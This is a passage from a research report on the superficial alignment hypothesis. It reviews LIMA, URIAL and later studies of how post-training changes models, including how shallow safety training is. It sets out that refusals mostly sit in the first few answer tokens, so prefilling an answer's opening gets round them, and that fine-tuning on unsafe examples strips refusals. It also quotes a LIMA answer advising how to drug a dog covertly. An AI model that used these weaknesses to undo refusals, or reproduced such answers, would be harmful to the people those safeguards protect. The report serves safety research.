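| Subject | Base model | After 80 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
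| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

The gains were larger in larger models and carried over to new questions, since 34 of the 40 had no similar question in the training set. To check whether any well-written text would do, Solaiman and Dennison trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. This lowered a standard toxicity score by less than training on the 80 answers did. Training on the answers changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point on most of the arithmetic and language tests they ran. They speculate that the model draws on text in its pretraining data that already expresses the desired attitude, an idea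 close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which was proposed two years later.

How they chose the dataset's size also fits that reading. In trial runs, a few measures, mostly of form, levelled off at around 60 examples: correct punctuation, whether the model answered the question at all, and whether its answers were as long as the training answers. The ratings for content had more room to improve, and on terrorism they barely changed, although with 15 answers per subject a gap of 0.21 could easily be chance in either direction.

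An average rating also doesn't show what a single answer may contain. For each subject, the paper prints typical answers, those rated closest to the model's average. One question comes from a child whose teacher is abusing them. The base model told the child not to question the teacher. The fine-tuned model, which averages 3.93 out of 5, recognised the abuse and advised telling the police or another adult. That was a huge improvement, but the answer also said the child "should be very grateful" to have a choice in the matter, which Solaiman and Dennison call actively harmful.

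### LIMA's thousand examples

LIMA introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis and reported its best-known test. Zhou and colleagues took LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, and trained it on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from websites: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves, in a uniform, helpful tone, and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

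In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of another model, and said which answer was better or that neither was significantly better. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. The researchers then read 50 of LIMA's answers and judged half excellent and 12% failures.

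Smaller experiments tested what made the thousand examples work. They used a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the helpfulness of its responses from 1 to 6.

- With 2,000 training examples each, filtered Stack Exchange answers gave clearly better results than wikiHow articles, which are also well written but all answer "how to" questions. The researchers credit the variety of the prompts, while granting that the two sites differ in other ways.
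- Removing the quality filter from the Stack Exchange data cost half a point.
- Increasing the Stack Exchange data up to sixteenfold brought no improvement.

The plateau applies to adding more examples of the same kind, but adding a missing kind can help a great deal. LIMA's thousand training examples contained no multi-turn conversations, and in ten test conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After 30 conversations were added to the training set, it failed on one of 46. The grader scored only helpfulness, so the plateau doesn't show how sixteen times as much data would affect the rate of false statements or unsafe answers.

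Thirteen of the thousand examples dealt with safety, and in each the answer partly or fully rejected a malicious or offensive request and explained why. Zhou and colleagues then gave LIMA 30 sensitive prompts. It responded safely to six of the ten with malicious intent and 18 of the other 20, or 80% overall. If the ten malicious prompts were a random sample of such requests, the 95% confidence interval for the share LIMA handles safely would run from 26% to 88%.

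LIMA refused outright when someone asked for a celebrity's home address, but it was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the bad intent was implicit. In the paper's example, a user is fed up with a neighbour's barking dog and wants to slip something into its food that will "look natural". LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Thirteen examples were evidently enough to teach the model how to refuse, but recognising when to refuse is harder, as it is with saying "I don't know".

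### How far the objections to LIMA hold

Critics have made several complaints about this evidence. One is that the headline figure of 43% includes ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer outright in the other 57% of cases. The paper states this openly, and GPT-4 was the strongest model available at the time, so the objection is mainly to the emphasis. Training on a thousand examples still produced a model that people often found as good as far more heavily trained products.

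The complaint about benchmarks is more serious, and it holds fully for factual error. Zhou and colleagues relied on human preferences and their own reading of the answers, and did not run the standard tests of knowledge, reasoning or truthfulness that would let others compare models. Human comparisons may well be a better guide to usefulness than a public benchmark whose questions have leaked into training text, and the annotators agreed with one another reasonably well, at 82% with half credit for some ties. But agreement about which answer is better doesn't measure how often the answers are wrong. If LIMA invented a court case in one answer out of fifty, it could still win most of its comparisons, and the paper's results would not show how often this happened.

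A test of average quality partly misses the purpose of RLHF, which is to make bad outputs rare. In practice, though, RLHF was not aimed only at that. InstructGPT's labelers ranked outputs mainly for helpfulness, and some of the improvement from their rankings was the same as what LIMA achieved with a thousand examples.

The LIMA team wrote most of its test prompts itself and reported safety results only for LIMA. Without scores for GPT-4 or Claude on the same 30 safety prompts, we can't tell whether 80% is good or poor by comparison. People tend to overrate the security of systems that only they have tried to break, so the result looks worse given that LIMA failed a fifth of a test set by its own makers. The team acknowledges that LIMA is less robust than commercial models and that "an unlucky sample during decoding or an adversarial prompt" can produce a weak answer. By this report's standard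 for accountability, LIMA's measured safety rate is bad, and 30 prompts are too few to estimate it precisely.

### Prompting a base model

Solaiman and Dennison wondered whether a few examples in the prompt could have the same effect as fine-tuning. If they can, the base model was already capable of the assistant's behaviour. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how chat models differ from their base models token by token, then pursued this idea.

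In one experiment, a chat model wrote an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position, the experimenters gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the chat model's token. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the two models had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three were largely words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", plus words that begin refusals and warnings. The models mostly agreed on names, dates and figures. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

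This is good evidence that the facts in a chat model's answer come from pretraining, but weaker evidence that the differences between the base and chat models are unimportant. The base model is given everything the chat model has written so far, so if the chat model opens with "I cannot", the base model will probably continue the refusal, and nearly every token after that will count as agreement. Lin and colleagues found that the differences are concentrated at the start of an answer. Changing two or three early tokens can determine whether the model refuses or complies.

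The prompting method, URIAL, doesn't change the model's weights. It adds about a thousand tokens before the user's question, consisting of a description of a helpful, honest assistant, adapted from the one used for Llama 2, and three sample questions with carefully styled answers. One sample question asks how best to torture a friend who stole some money, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests other steps. To compare URIAL with fine-tuning, the researchers used 800 ordinary requests and 200 designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 graded the answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT graded the rest for safety.

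| Base model | Method | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Plain template, no examples | 3.14 | 1.57 |
| | URIAL, three examples | 4.16 | 4.29 |
| | Chat model with RLHF | 4.26 | 5.00 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | URIAL, three examples | 4.50 | 4.92 |
| | Chat model with SFT | 4.29 | 4.75 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Plain template, no examples | 3.78 | 1.50 |
| | URIAL, three examples | 4.65 | 4.96 |
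| | Chat model with RLHF | 4.54 | 5.00 |

On these scores, three examples in a prompt match or beat supervised fine-tuning on Mistral and come very close to RLHF on the larger Llama 2. Models using URIAL were still weak at coding and mathematics, as were the other open models tested. Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a replacement for training in every case. The choice of examples also affects safety. When they gave the smaller Llama 2 eight examples, adding one on safety and others on subjects such as mathematics and poetry, its safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, while its other scores slipped.

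Fine-tuning sometimes made answers worse. When asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name, Mistral with URIAL gave the new name, Meta, while the fine-tuned Mistral answered that it had not changed. This is only one case, and no one checked GPT-4's factuality grades against a reference, but it suggests that training on labels can damage knowledge the base model had.

The same table gives a reason not to rely on a prompt for control. Without URIAL's thousand-token prompt, the larger Llama 2 scores 1.50 for safety, lower than the smaller one. All of the protection is in the prompt, which whoever runs the model can delete. Fine-tuning at least puts the protection in the weights, so getting around it takes further training or a clever enough prompt.

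### Recovering a chat model's answers

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, examined whether a prompted base model can give nearly the same answers as a particular chat model, which is a stricter test. Earlier studies had found that chat models give less varied answers than base models, which might mean that post-training suppresses useful information. Lake and colleagues used 434 short questions on disputed matters and 50 open-ended ones. On the disputed questions, Llama 2's base model usually answered yes or no and might give a different answer on the next attempt, whereas the chat model tended to present both sides in one long answer, so the variety appeared within its answers rather than between them. Most of the material the chat model left out was unhelpful.

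URIAL's prompt did less well here than in the earlier study. On the disputed questions, GPT-4 gave the 7-billion-weight base Llama 2 with URIAL 4.00 for helpfulness and 3.64 for factuality. The chat model scored 4.78 and 4.26, with answers twice as long. Lake and colleagues then improved the prompt by replacing the human-written example answers with the chat model's own, choosing examples to suit each question, and adding hints about what the answer should contain. With both examples and hints, the base models' answers resembled the chat models' answers as closely as the chat models' answers resembled one another.

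They conclude that current training captures the useful part of what a base model can already do and does not extend it. The hints weaken this conclusion somewhat, because telling a model roughly what a good answer contains supplies some of the judgement that post-training is meant to provide, and a user who asks a question normally has no such hint to give. The experiment shows that the base model can produce the answer, but the error rate depends on how often it would do so without a hint, and labels can change that a great deal without adding any new ability. The experiment also covers open-ended questions but not mathematics or code, where Lambert's objection to the hypothesis is strongest.

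### Following instructions by accident

If the behaviour is so easy to bring out, training aimed at something else might do it too. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found two ways this happens. They trained one model on answers without the questions, and it still followed instructions. They trained another on instructions and answers from a single narrow field, such as poetry, and it wrote recipes when asked. Both did less well than models given ordinary instruction tuning.

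To test how small a change could make a base model follow instructions, researchers wrote a simple language model by hand from a few rules and combined its next-token probabilities with the base model's. The combination followed instructions, although no one had trained either part to do so.

This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis about as directly as any experiment could, at least for the skill of following instructions. It is also a problem for developers who want control. A firm that fine-tunes a base model to write poetry, and tests only the poetry, may release a model that will also attempt whatever else people ask of it. The main advantage of a small dataset for tracing faults is that people can read it, but reading these examples would not reveal this behavior.

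### Whether "a few thousand labels" still describes practice

Developers used far more than a few thousand labels to build Olmo 3, a leading open assistant. The project's public SFT dataset alone is more than 2,000 times the size of LIMA's and about 27,000 times the size of Solaiman and Dennison's.

In a recipe like Tülu 3's, other models write most of the examples and automatic checks replace some of the human judges. Such a recipe could therefore contain fewer human judgements than InstructGPT's did, even with millions of examples. People still decide which model writes the examples, which examples to keep and what the automatic checks reward, but each of those decisions affects thousands of examples.

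The growth makes accountability harder. At a minute per example, one person could read LIMA's whole training set in 17 hours. Reading the Olmo 3 examples at the same pace would take almost 36,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work.

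## Experiments that measure what post-training changes

The best-known results from LIMA and URIAL come mostly from judges who compared or graded whole answers. These judgments mix layout with correctness, so they can't show whether a few examples taught a model anything beyond what a good answer looks like. Later experiments separate the two by counting different kinds of mistakes, restricting which part of the model may change, or comparing the inner workings of a base model and the chat model built from it.

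### Style, skill and the number of examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets that grew from 100 to as many as 10,000 examples. They chose tasks with checkable answers, including programming, questions that take several steps to answer, and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

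P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b differs between models and tasks. If b were 5, each doubling of the examples would raise accuracy by 15%, and it would take 32 times as many examples to double it. The curve has to flatten before accuracy reaches 100%, so a developer can't use it to work out how many labels would bring errors down to one in a thousand.

To see what the extra examples improved, the researchers collected Llama 3's wrong answers before training and after training on 100, 1,000 and all of the examples. GPT-4o marked the formatting and reasoning mistakes in each answer. Formatting mistakes fell sharply after 100 examples and then hardly changed, while reasoning mistakes kept falling. Solaiman and Dennison had likewise seen their measures of form level off at around 60 examples.

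The paper also reports that the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning mistakes (r² of 0.98 for mathematics and 0.99 for multi-step questions) than with formatting mistakes (0.93 and 0.83). Each correlation rests on only four training sizes, and at least for mathematics, the two values are too close together to provide much evidence about causes. The mistake counts are better evidence. They contradict the idea that a small set of examples achieves everything post-training can, but they don't show that the later examples created a new ability. Raghavendra and colleagues allow that the models may have learned to apply reasoning they could already do.

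They also trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version got 14.7% of GSM8K's test questions right and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o's preferences followed accuracy. The specially trained model scored 36% and won 57% of comparisons, while the other model scored 21% and won 20%.

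A reward model trained on judgements like the ones made on mathematics would reward well-presented wrong answers. The judge here was a language model. People checking the sums might have done better, but InstructGPT's labelers were also told to put helpfulness first.

The researchers also wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3's pretraining data ends. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After training on multi-step questions about other subjects, it answered 32% correctly, although that training contained no later news. Some later text may have been in the pretraining data, or the trained model may have been better at guessing. Either way, a change in how a model uses what it already learned can look like an increase in knowledge.

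### Retraining only the output layer

A model's many layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h. A final matrix W then converts h into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the probabilities. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, left everything before that matrix untouched and added an adjustable part to the matrix itself:

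scores = (W + ΔW) h

They trained ΔW to make the base model's next-token probabilities match those of the finished chat model, by minimising the KL divergence between them. They define superficial knowledge as whatever a change to this last step can capture, since the earlier layers still process the text exactly as before. They tested two sizes of Llama 2 on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA, which measures factual answers, and on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

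| Llama 2 model | Correct on GSM8K | True and informative on TruthfulQA | Harm score on AdvBench (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, base | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| with LIMA | 5.8% | 42% | 4.63 |
| with URIAL | 4.9% | 41% | 1.29 |
| with new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| chat model | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |
| 13 billion weights, base | 6.6% | 23% | 4.34 |
| with LIMA | 11.4% | 51% | 4.61 |
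| with URIAL | 17.7% | 50% | 1.23 |
| with new output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 1.00 |
| chat model | 32.4% | 71% | 1.00 |

Replacing the output layer matched the chat model on harmful requests and on a separate test of toxic language. With both model sizes pooled, it recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. The smaller model recovered 94% of the truthfulness gain, but the larger one recovered only 67%. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a decline with size would be worrying because products mostly run on larger models.

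LIMA made both models more harmful than their base versions on this test. A base model often rambles when asked for something harmful, but a model that has learned to answer questions may comply. LIMA's 13 safety examples evidently did not prevent this in Llama 2.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities at each position in an answer. The base and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens, and the new output layer removed almost all of that difference but left more of the difference later in the answer. Lin and colleagues also found the largest differences at the start. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the models were asked for the total cost of some pastries. The plain base model added the three unit prices and gave $203. With the new output layer, it set out the steps as the chat model does and calculated the cost of each item correctly, but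 wrongly added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model gave the right total, $694.

That wrong answer is probably worse for a user than the base model's, because it looks as if somebody checked it. The new matrix learned from a finished chat model's full set of probabilities at every token, which is much more guidance than a few thousand answers or comparisons provide. The experiment therefore does not show that a few labels are enough to control even the superficial part.

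### Task complexity

Examples, adjusted weights and prompts are hard to compare as measures of how little a model needs to perform a task. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues measure all three by the length of a computer program in bits.

They start with a task T, which consists of possible inputs, how often each one occurs, and a rule for scoring answers. For GSM8K the inputs are word problems and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is then the length of the shortest program that reaches it. If the program may also use a model's weights, θ, without counting their length, the definition becomes

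C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P using θ ≥ δ }

A program that solves word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, but one that can call a pretrained model may need only a few lines of instructions. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks need long programs without the model and short ones with it.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built programs of three kinds and recorded their lengths and scores. The first kind contains a prompt with worked examples, the second contains training data and the code to fine-tune the model on it, and the third contains ready-made adjustments to the weights. All run in Python, whose libraries count as part of the machine and so don't add to a program's length.

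The programs store prompts and training data in compressed form and use the model to decompress them. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 then takes one bit to store, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Examples that resemble what the model would have written anyway therefore take up hardly any space.

Before adaptation, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. The best programs of about this length were mostly prompts. The Python script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits by itself, so the compressed examples probably account for only about 650 of the 4,358 bits. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43.

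Higher scores required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B needed about 151 kilobytes to reach 78.4% on GSM8K, and larger programs barely improved on that. SmolLM3, Hugging Face's 3-billion-weight model, leveled off only at about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly enough to store all 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the best program was in effect a new copy of the model.

This figure is an upper bound, and probably a loose one. The GSM8K training data take up about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or under 4 megabytes, according to the paper. A program that contained those data and repeated the same training would in principle produce the same weights.

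Post-training shortened the programs needed to reach a model's best score. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and 25 million on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as "use only lowercase". After the developers' own post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits did little better, a reduction of at least 500-fold for mathematics and 2,500-fold for instructions. Maximum scores also rose, with SmolLM3's going from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

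The post-training that produced this collapse used far more data than a few thousand labels. SmolLM3's used 37.5 billion unique tokens, and the Olmo 3 family's used 45 billion. Both included training data for GSM8K and for IFEval's type of instruction, so some of the collapse may come from practice on the kinds of question in the test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and ran further comparisons on two other benchmarks to try to separate the effects.

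Raghavendra and colleagues, like Lambert, took the hypothesis to mean that performance should stop improving after a few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' framework instead makes the target score part of the definition, so a short program may be enough to reach 72% on a task where reaching 90% takes far more information. They also argue, against Chen and colleagues, that there is no reason to count only changes to the output layer as superficial. Retraining only that layer of Olmo3-7B produced longer and less accurate programs than prompts and small amounts of training data did.

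The reply to Chen is convincing on the choice of method. The reply to Raghavendra removes the contradiction partly by changing the question. The paper does not set a length below which adaptation counts as superficial or a score above which it counts as success, so the hypothesis becomes a matter of degree and both sides can accept the same curve.

The high-scoring end of that curve is the difficult part for accountability. A model that answers 72.2% of school mathematics questions correctly still gets more than one in four wrong. Results on mathematics, translation and instruction following are also weak evidence about the three harms in question, because none of these tasks tests whether a model states facts reliably, keeps personal details private or avoids copying. In principle, the measure could cover copying if the task were to output a given page. If a very short prompt were enough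 to produce the page, nearly all of the information would have to be in the weights.

### What a model represents and what it answers

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks some information, or because it has the information but doesn't use it in the answer. Researchers look for the information with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used probes to test whether post-training affects the information a model has or its use of that information. He studied six open base models with 4 to 12 billion weights, from the Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Apertus families, and their post-trained versions.

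He first asked the models whether German texts came from a person or from an AI. The texts were short chat messages, segments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Instead of counting one-word answers, he measured how strongly each model leaned towards "AI" for every text. The results can be put as a percentage: given one AI text and one human text at random, how often does the model lean further towards "AI" for the right one? Guessing gives 50%. (Laubrock reports a related statistic, d′, from which the percentages here follow.)

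For a typical model, probes got about 83% of such pairs right for the chats, 97% for the newspaper segments and over 99% for the textbook summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did as well or better, so the probes were not detecting deep knowledge. The models' own answers were mostly close to chance. Several were clearly below it, which means features typical of AI text pushed those answers towards "human". Post-training lowered performance in 14 of 18 comparisons. On average, d′ fell by 0.34, or roughly ten percentage points near chance, usually during supervised fine-tuning.

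With negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training had the opposite effect. Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, but the base version of OLMo 2 ranked only about 71% of pairs correctly, and the base version of Apertus 27%. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 ranked 99% correctly and Apertus 100%. Two other base models already ranked every pair correctly.

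Post-training changed little on a third set of statements, which covered diverse facts without negation. OLMo 2 stayed at about 90%, close to the 94% that a probe could extract. Laubrock's explanation is that the models' answers on these facts were limited by what they had learned, whereas on negations they had the information but didn't use it. If that is right, labels can repair a large share of the errors where a model has the information but almost none where it lacks it, and a developer can't tell from the answer alone which kind an error is.

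To locate the change, he joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another (stitching). He also ran two versions on the same prompt and copied internal states from one to the other at chosen words (activation patching). The Apertus base model ranked 62% of the textbook pairs correctly, and its fine-tuned version ranked 49% correctly. Halfway through the network, copying the base model's states for the text itself into the fine-tuned model made almost no difference. Copying the states for the words after the text, where the prompt poses the question, raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy to 61%. Copying the fine-tuned model's states at those same words into the base model lowered the base model's accuracy to 38%.

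So by the middle of the network, post-training had mainly changed how the model used the text when processing the question. That supports the superficial alignment hypothesis for the text's representation, but the change wasn't confined to the last steps of processing, since the first eight of Apertus's 32 layers were enough to carry it in the stitching tests. With negations, the representation of the statement also changed. In OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's states for the statement into layer 12 of the base model transferred 82% of the repair. In three other models, copying at the best layer transferred between 19% and 45%. Some stitched and patched models also scored outside the range of the two versions they came from, so these results locate the change only roughly.

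Laubrock ran the most useful experiment for judging small label sets by changing the training data. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. In some runs he added 1,994 questions about who had written a news article, with either correct or random answers.

| Texts in the test | No authorship labels | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind as in training | 42% | 54% | 99.9% |
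| Segments from another newspaper | 48% | 48% | 94% |
| Textbook summaries | 47% | 51% | 84% |
| Chat messages | 51% | 44% | 34% |

Fine-tuning on two thousand correct labels made the model more accurate on similar texts, and much of the improvement carried over to other newspapers and to textbooks. On chat messages, the same labels made the model worse than guessing. The features that indicate AI authorship in news indicate human authorship in chats, but the model's answers still followed the news pattern. A probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the base model predicted the fine-tuned model's answers to individual chats fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

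A team that had tested this model only on news and textbooks would have reported a good rate, without seeing that it falls sharply on other kinds of text. Reading the labels would not have revealed the fault, because they were all correct.

Post-training also affected how the models weighed information in the prompt. Laubrock told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. An ideal observer's log-odds of "AI" should be ln 16, or 2.77, higher when told 80% than when told 20%. The base models' log-odds rose by 6% to 51% of that amount, while those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. The size of the effect depended on the wording, and post-trained models generally gave more extreme odds. Still, the direction fits what OpenAI found for GPT-4, whose stated probabilities became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

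Laubrock's paper has a single author, its authorship texts can't be shared, and its models are small. In many conditions a model gave the same one-word answer to nearly every text, so the percentages describe its leanings rather than what a user would have read. The training experiment also did not reproduce the decline seen after OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, which used about 940,000 conversations. A search of that dataset found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true and none to judge whether a text came from an AI, which hints at the cause.

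### Refusals and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report a result about safety training that resembles Chen's finding about the opening of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they compared base and chat versions of Gemma and Llama 2 and found that safety training often has most of its effect on the first few tokens. They connect this to several ways people get around a model's refusals.

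The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model begins to comply multiplied by the probability that it then continues. Suppose training cuts the first from 90% to 0.1% but leaves the second at 95%. A plain request now succeeds about once in a thousand tries, which would look very good in a test. But anyone who can supply the opening words of the answer still gets the rest 95% of the time. Some services let users supply those words, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do so.

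The same weakness could affect privacy and copying. A model that has learned to open with a refusal when someone requests a passage from a novel might still continue the passage if part of it were already written.

Even then, the model may contain the information needed to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment*, a 2025 paper on refusals partway through an answer, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's internal states at that marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones far better than its states at the words of the answer, and the separation improved as the harmful answer went on. As with Laubrock's negations, the model represents something that its output doesn't use. A developer could read this signal with a separate classifier, but the classifier would then enforce the standard rather than the model.

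Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose a reason why so little training can teach a model to refuse. They argue that when a model is already able to fulfil a harmful request, safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling the request and refusing it, and supply some stock ways of refusing. This is much simpler to learn than being helpful across thousands of subjects.

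Researchers removed parts of chat models and observed which abilities suffered. Only 1.3% to 1.4% of the units they examined mattered for safety alone, while others served both safety and general usefulness. They also compared a model's internal state after a harmful request alone with its state after the same request plus the start of either a refusal or a compliant answer. In safety-trained models, the state after the request alone was closer to the refusal state in every block of layers, whereas in models without safety training it was closer to the compliant one.

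This doesn't conflict with Qi and colleagues' result, because a preference can run through all of a model's layers and still weaken after a few tokens of output. Li and Kim accept this in an extended version of their hypothesis, in which the model should choose again between helping and refusing at each step. They add that refusals that held up this way might no longer count as "superficial", and that stopping advanced attacks may require defences outside the model.

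Their account fits harmful requests better than factual error. A question about how to build a bomb usually contains the evidence of harm, but a question about a professor's lawsuits looks the same whether or not the model has reliable information about him. To withhold private details, the model would have to recognise that the person is private, which the request may not mention. So even if a few examples easily teach a model to refuse harmful requests, that is poor evidence that a few could teach it when to abstain.

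### Fine-tuning a finished model again

A little further fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a general reason, which they call elasticity. They claim that further training returns a chat model towards its pretraining behaviour faster than one would expect from the small amount of new data, though the model does not drift back without further training.

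Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because better next-token prediction allows shorter codes. They consider a model that compresses a large dataset (pretraining), a small one (alignment) and an even smaller disturbance. As the disturbance grows, compression of the two older datasets gets worse at rates inversely proportional to their sizes:

size of dataset × change in fit ≈ constant

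They compare this to two springs in a row, where the same force stretches the weaker one further. InstructGPT's SFT set had about one token for every 540,000 in pretraining, so, up to a constant factor, a small disturbance would damage the model's fit to those written answers 540,000 times faster than its fit to the pretraining text. For Olmo 3, with 45 billion tokens of post-training and 5.93 trillion of pretraining, the ratio is only about 130. If the theory holds, larger post-training datasets should have made chat models much harder to disturb.

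However, the theorem describes a model that fits all the data at once, while developers train in sequence. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as their main theoretical limitation.

They tested the idea in two ways. In the first, they saved three successive versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning and trained each on answers from the others. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 combinations of model, dataset and pair of versions. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier version's answers may also have been more predictable, which would lower the loss without any pull back towards the pretrained model.

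In the other test, the researchers trained Llama 2 and Gemma models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. Scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on negative ones. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the effect was stronger in the larger models. It was also stronger in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text.

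This result is troubling for a developer who hopes to make refusals last by adding more examples of the same kind. It is less certain that pretraining pulls the model back. The second round of training rewarded unsafe answers directly, so the models may have been learning the new data rather than returning to their pretrained behaviour, and the scores may have levelled off because they could hardly go lower. The result is also hard to reconcile with the formula, under which the effect of a larger safety dataset should fade more slowly. The better-trained models may have fallen faster partly because they started higher, although that would not explain why they ended up lower.

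### Proposed remedies

Several methods are meant to make safety training affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. The researchers measured how strongly training had suppressed each token in 200 unsafe answers. Total suppression over the first 128 tokens was about three times as large as after ordinary DPO on all three models they tested. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models were also more resistant when an attacker supplied the opening of an answer. The 200 answers came from the same distribution as the training data, so the suppression figures do not show how well the method would work on unfamiliar requests.

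Other methods protect a model's existing safety training during fine-tuning on a new task. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that limits changes to the probabilities of the first few tokens. Li and Kim froze 7.5% of the model's components, chosen for their importance to safety, and report that refusals survived much better than with common methods that train only a small set of added weights. They also did the original safety training of LLaMA-7B by adjusting only about 20% of its weights, ones that seemed to serve no other purpose, with no measurable loss of usefulness. They tried this only with supervised fine-tuning, not with PPO or DPO.

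Chen and colleagues took a model whose safety training had been broken and attached the adjusted output matrix from their earlier experiment. This recovered 88% of the lost effect and did not lower the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

Freezing components, limiting the loss and reattaching a matrix only work if whoever fine-tunes the model chooses to use them. They help a company adapt a model for its customers without accidentally damaging its refusals, but they don't stop someone with a copy of the weights from removing the refusals on purpose. Ji and colleagues also mention cleaning the pretraining data, which they call effective but not cost-effective.

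## Training experiments on factual error

A labeler can usually judge a refusal from the request alone, but has to know the answer or look it up to spot a factual error. Training on labels still reduced InstructGPT's errors. On TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The gain was just as large on questions that had not been chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong. On customers' tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, such as summaries, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%.

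That is a large gain from human labels, though 21% is still a high rate. In a summary, the facts the model needs are already in the prompt, as they were for the GPT-2 models that avoided errors by copying. Summaries, extraction and questions about a supplied text made up under 9% of the customer prompts used for the reward model, while questions the model had to answer from its own knowledge made up 12.4%. The comparison with GPT-3 also combines the effects of SFT and RLHF, so it doesn't show which of them produced the gain.

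### Facts the model has not learned

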